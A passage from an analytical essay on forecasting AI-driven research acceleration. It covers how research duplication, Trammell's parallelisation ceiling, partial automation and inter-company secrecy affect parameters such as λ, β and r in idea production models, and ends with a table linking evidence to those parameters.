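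The agents' λ could be higher or lower than human researchers', because copies of one model duplicate more work than people do but have fewer reasons to hide their results. The pandoc experiment gave a very rough estimate of 0.4 for λ, on a task unlike AI research.

Davidson and Houlden do not adjust for this difference. Their simulations vary how well researchers work in parallel, but independently of *r*. They reason that a higher λ should make a forecaster infer a higher β, because the historical evidence fixes the ratio of λ to β. That is right for uncertainty about human researchers' λ. But if AI agents coordinate better or worse than people did, λ changes while β stays the same, so *r* changes. With their middle values, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.5 would lower *r* from 1.2 to 1.

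Competition between companies requires the same care. Davidson's 2023 model of AI development covers spending and chips as well as software. Anyone who models a whole industry in this way has to decide whether to use a lower λ because rival companies repeat one another's work. The answer depends on whether the duplication grows with research effort.

In the extreme case where four equal companies share nothing and all do exactly the same research, the industry advances only as fast as one company with a quarter of the total effort. But if all four double their effort, the industry speeds up by the same factor as a single company doubling its effort, so the duplication lowers θ and leaves λ unchanged. If each company's effort doubles every year, the industry stays two years behind where a merged company would be. If effort grows instead because new companies keep entering and repeating the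 same work, the extra effort adds nothing and λ is zero.

Real companies are far from both extremes. Most recent growth has come from a few companies getting larger, which suggests that competition between them mainly affects θ. The growing number of people and agents inside each company may affect λ.

### Trammell's ceiling

In the idea production function, more researchers always help. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be right for very large numbers of researchers. Doubling all the inputs to a factory can at least double the output, since they can be used to build a second factory, but a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if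 someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test many improvements at once. Trammell calls such tools *parallelisation technology*. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that today's parallelisation technology can put to use.

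AI research has at least two bottlenecks of this kind. Some calculations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not make each one shorter. AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, which would explain why economists could ignore the ceiling. Automation could increase the number of researchers so quickly that the ceiling becomes the tighter limit.

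He describes three possible outcomes when the usual model predicts acceleration. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates, though more gradually. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but will not make it keep rising.

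A simple version of the formula shows what these outcomes might look like. Suppose λ is 0.7, β is 0.5, and the ceiling rises in proportion to *A*<sup>φ</sup>. When the ceiling is the tighter limit, the growth rate of technology is proportional to *A*<sup>λφ−β</sup>. If φ is 1, the ceiling rises as fast as effort, and each doubling of technology takes 13% less time than the last. If φ is 0.8, each doubling takes only 4% less time. If φ is about 0.71, every doubling takes the same time, and below that progress slows.

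The ceiling's starting height matters as well as how fast it rises. Suppose φ is 0.71 and the ceiling starts at ten times the effort available just after automation. Progress accelerates until methods are about 3,000 times better, then continues at a constant rate. If the ceiling starts at 1,000 times the available effort, methods can improve about 30 billion-fold before reaching it. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve between a million-fold and ten quadrillion-fold after automation before it reaches its own limits, so a high ceiling might never matter. Nobody has measured φ or the starting height.

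Trammell accepts that AI can speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems could become better at choosing experiments, and developers may eventually be able to make them think more differently from one another than people do. AI systems are also unlikely to leave a laboratory to found a competitor, and some growth models suggest that fewer such departures would help progress greatly. For now, though, he sees AI systems' similarity to one another as a severe limitation, and says that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

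AI systems may also be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with everything the others know and can immediately read their code and records. Trammell agrees that this could raise the ceiling a great deal when AI takes over from human researchers. But the ceiling would rise only once, and if the number of researchers kept growing, it would eventually reach the new ceiling.

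Waiting for training runs may slow progress less than it seems, because developers can use some software improvements to shorten training. In one version of their model, Davidson and Houlden assumed that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and their main probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. That result doesn't cover coordination between researchers, and it assumes that developers can keep shortening training.

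To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and comparing how far each group gets in a fixed time. Because every group would start from the same program, the comparison could separate the effect of adding agents from the growing difficulty of later improvements. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much they can raise the ceiling. The speedrun's existing records could also help. If its improvements work independently of one another, a large group could have found them all at once, but if they work only in combination, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

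The pandoc experiment came close to this design, but its task was easier to divide. Even a NanoGPT version would miss methods that work only at large scale.

### Is the feedback loop already strong enough?

Companies have not yet automated all of AI research, but AI already contributes to it. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this contribution is large enough to make progress accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

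- *The return to research*, which is λ/β in the formula used here. They put it at 1, because both AI methods and research effort seem to have roughly tripled every year.
- *The gain in ability from better methods*. A 2.7-fold improvement in methods adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- *The gain in research effort from more capable AI*, which nobody has measured well.

If the first two quantities are 1 and 6.5, progress accelerates when each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for progress to accelerate.

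Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Estimates of Claude's benefit to engineers were close to zero in early 2025, and Claude had gained about 16 points since then, so the survey implies a productivity gain of 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

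The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research, which organisation can affect. At 9% per point, the loop would sustain itself if the return were about 1.8 instead of 1. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that methods improve tenfold a year. If effort still tripled each year, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. That return may be too high, since research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI, for example, said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

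An acceleration could also be short. Suppose that training depends on two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost only halves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a similar limit for research that AI can only partly do. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks and people must do the rest, unlimited computing power can raise research capacity by at most this factor:

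$$\frac{1}{(1-f)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here σ, which is below 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is 0.5, automating half of the tasks can raise capacity at most fourfold, and automating 90% can raise it at most 100-fold. This limit disappears once AI can do every task, but Trammell's ceiling would remain.

Progress could also accelerate through links between fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

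The same reasoning applies to companies that learn from one another. Suppose that a 1% improvement in one company's methods raises its own speed of improvement by 0.7% and its rival's by 0.4%. If only one company improves, its speed rises by less than its methods do, so its growth rate falls. If both improve by 1%, each company's speed rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. Halving the benefit to rivals would reduce that 1.1% to 0.9%, which is below the 1% threshold for acceleration. When the industry is close to this threshold, secrecy could therefore prevent growth from accelerating, rather than just postpone progress, even if no company could cross the threshold alone.

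### Which evidence informs which parameter

The evidence on organisation bears on different parts of these models:

| Evidence | What it mainly informs | How secure it is | What it could change in a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost contact between scientists | θ | Good for individuals' output, weak for the speed of a field | Dates |
| Secrecy and restricted access | θ, and *R* through the incentive to invest | Fairly good that access helps later work, but nobody has measured the effect in frontier AI | Dates, and possibly acceleration |
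| Duplication | λ if it grows with effort, otherwise θ | Weak, with only a few small experiments on AI agents | Long-run growth and acceleration |
| Early convergence | How far the current approach can go | Weak, because the results depend on the task | When progress levels off |

The evidence on lost contact is the strongest, but it has only a small effect on forecasts of AI. Extending the wartime losses to a whole field gave a speed of roughly 89% of normal. If θ fell by that much in a field whose effort doubled every year, the eventual delay would be about four months with λ at 0.5. If we assume that secrecy slows the improvement of methods by a quarter, the delay is ten months in methods, or three to four months in AI as a whole. Both estimates assume that researchers remain mostly human and that effort keeps growing quickly. A forecaster whose range for some milestone is several years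 wide can reasonably ignore these delays.

Uncertainty about duplication should widen the range of forecasts, because plausible values of λ lie on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. The experiments on AI agents are too small and too different from frontier research to narrow that range much. Forecasters who take *r* from human data should at least try values of λ above and below the human value while keeping β fixed.

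Early convergence on one approach is hardest to include, because the idea production function has a single level of technology and doesn't distinguish between approaches. The nearest equivalent is the limit on software in Davidson and Houlden's model, where *r* falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1, and progress stops accelerating, after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If software could improve a trillion-fold, progress would accelerate until software was 100 times better. If researchers had all settled on an approach that could improve only a million-fold, acceleration would end after a tenfold improvement. Forecasters would see little sign of this in past growth rates, because an approach can improve quickly until it comes close to its limit.
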